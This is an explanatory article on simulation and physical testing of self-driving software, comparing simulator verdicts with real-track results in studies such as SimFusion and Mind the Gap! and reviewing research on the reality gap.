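SimFusion needed 31% fewer detailed simulations than searches that used only the detailed simulator. Collecting the training data for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours. Spreading that time over six searches raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds.

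The classifier seems to explain only part of the improvement. SimFusion outperformed a version that chose between the simulators at random by 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. If those percentages apply to the averages in the table, random choice achieved roughly 70% of the gain over the detailed simulator alone.

SimFusion is better suited to finding failures than to showing that a scenario is safe. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the motorway scenarios failed. A search can miss some failures and still be useful if it finds many others, but these error rates are too high for a tester who needs a reliable pass. The detailed simulator may also be wrong, and a "confirmed" failure has still only happened in simulation.

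### From the simulator to a small physical car

*Mind the Gap!* compared simulated and physical driving using the Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale vehicle, on the track that Stocco and colleagues later used for their 2023 replication. The team trained three types of steering network (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) separately for each environment. All six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

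The team then applied 19 types of corruption, such as blur and fog, to the camera images at five levels of severity. It tested each of the 285 combinations of network type, corruption and level for one lap in the simulator and one on the physical track. Each lap had one of three outcomes: success, a brief departure from which the car recovered, or a departure that ended the lap.

Counts from several of the paper's tables, which differ by a run or two, give an estimate of how many verdicts carried over:

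| Result in the simulator | Passed on the physical track | Failed on the physical track |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 61 | 25 |
| Failed | about 18 | about 180 |

About nine in ten simulated failures also occurred with the physical car. Simulated passes were less reliable, since 29% of the passing combinations failed on the physical track. In this experiment, violations that occurred only on the physical track were slightly more common than violations that occurred only in the simulator.

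A car that fails in both environments may fail for different reasons. The team gave each lap a severity score based on the type of departure and the section of track where it happened. The scores matched in 165 of the 285 combinations, and 61 of those were shared passes. The other 104 were failures of the same type in the same section, out of about 180 shared failures. In the rest, the car failed in a different place or in a different way, but a tester who compares only the verdicts would still count these as agreement.

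The simulated and physical cars used separately trained networks, which may explain some of the differences between their results. The team also ran each combination only once in each environment, so some of the mismatches may be ordinary variation between runs. Strong corruption probably makes almost any network fail, which would raise the number of shared failures.

Adversarial attacks gave the opposite result from the corruptions. The team added a fixed pattern to the camera images to force the car to one side. Of the 36 attack settings, 16 had a less severe effect on the physical car than on the simulated one, and none had a more severe effect. Chauffeur failed in eight of 12 settings in the simulator and in none on the physical track. A tester who relied on the simulator would have overestimated the danger of these attacks.

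Without any disturbance, the steering angles in the two environments had statistically indistinguishable distributions, but the cars' positions on the track differed, and the physical cars took less smooth paths. The distribution of angles doesn't include their order, which can determine where the car ends up, as in the bicycle example. The team suggests that noisier images and the delay between a steering command and the movement of the wheels also contributed.

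The simulator could still help the team choose physical tests. From the 86 combinations that had passed in simulation, the team selected the 42 in which the network was most uncertain about its steering. Testing only these on the track would have found 21 of the 25 physical failures and avoided 44 tests. The paper estimates that this would save about 13 hours, but at its stated average of five minutes per test, 44 tests take less than four hours.

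### The reality gap for full-size cars

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated drive and the corresponding real one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of it. In 76% of them, researchers tried to reduce the gap, for example by making camera images or traffic more realistic. Perception was the most common focus, with 84 studies, while only 22 considered the gap as a whole.

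More realistic images don't necessarily give more accurate verdicts. A filter may make a simulated road look convincing to a person but remove a detail the network relies on. To check whether verdicts have improved, researchers need to compare the car's driving and its safety violations. The review sorts the studies' measurements into four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies reported measurements from more than one group.

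A small car on a mat is also a limited substitute for a full-size one, because it weighs little and moves at walking pace. In the 2023 replication, even the small car's open-loop results differed from those of its simulated copy, with false alarms only on the physical car. The Passat experiment used a full-size car, but it compared the drives with open-loop results instead of a simulation of the same street.

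Vehicle-in-the-loop testing is a compromise between simulation and a full road test. A real car drives on a road or test track while a computer adds simulated traffic to the data that its driving software receives. In the review, 28 studies used this method on the road. It can expose slow brakes, loose steering or a computer that reacts too late, which a simulator that pauses for each calculation would hide. Nobody gets hurt if the car fails to avoid a simulated pedestrian. But if the computer supplies the pedestrian's position directly, the test can't show whether the car's cameras would recognise a real pedestrian.

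Chance affects the results of physical tests as it does simulated ones, and repeating physical tests takes longer. Forty runs are enough to distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 30% one. At five minutes per run, 40 physical runs of each of the 285 combinations in *Mind the Gap!* would have taken 950 hours on an 11-metre track.
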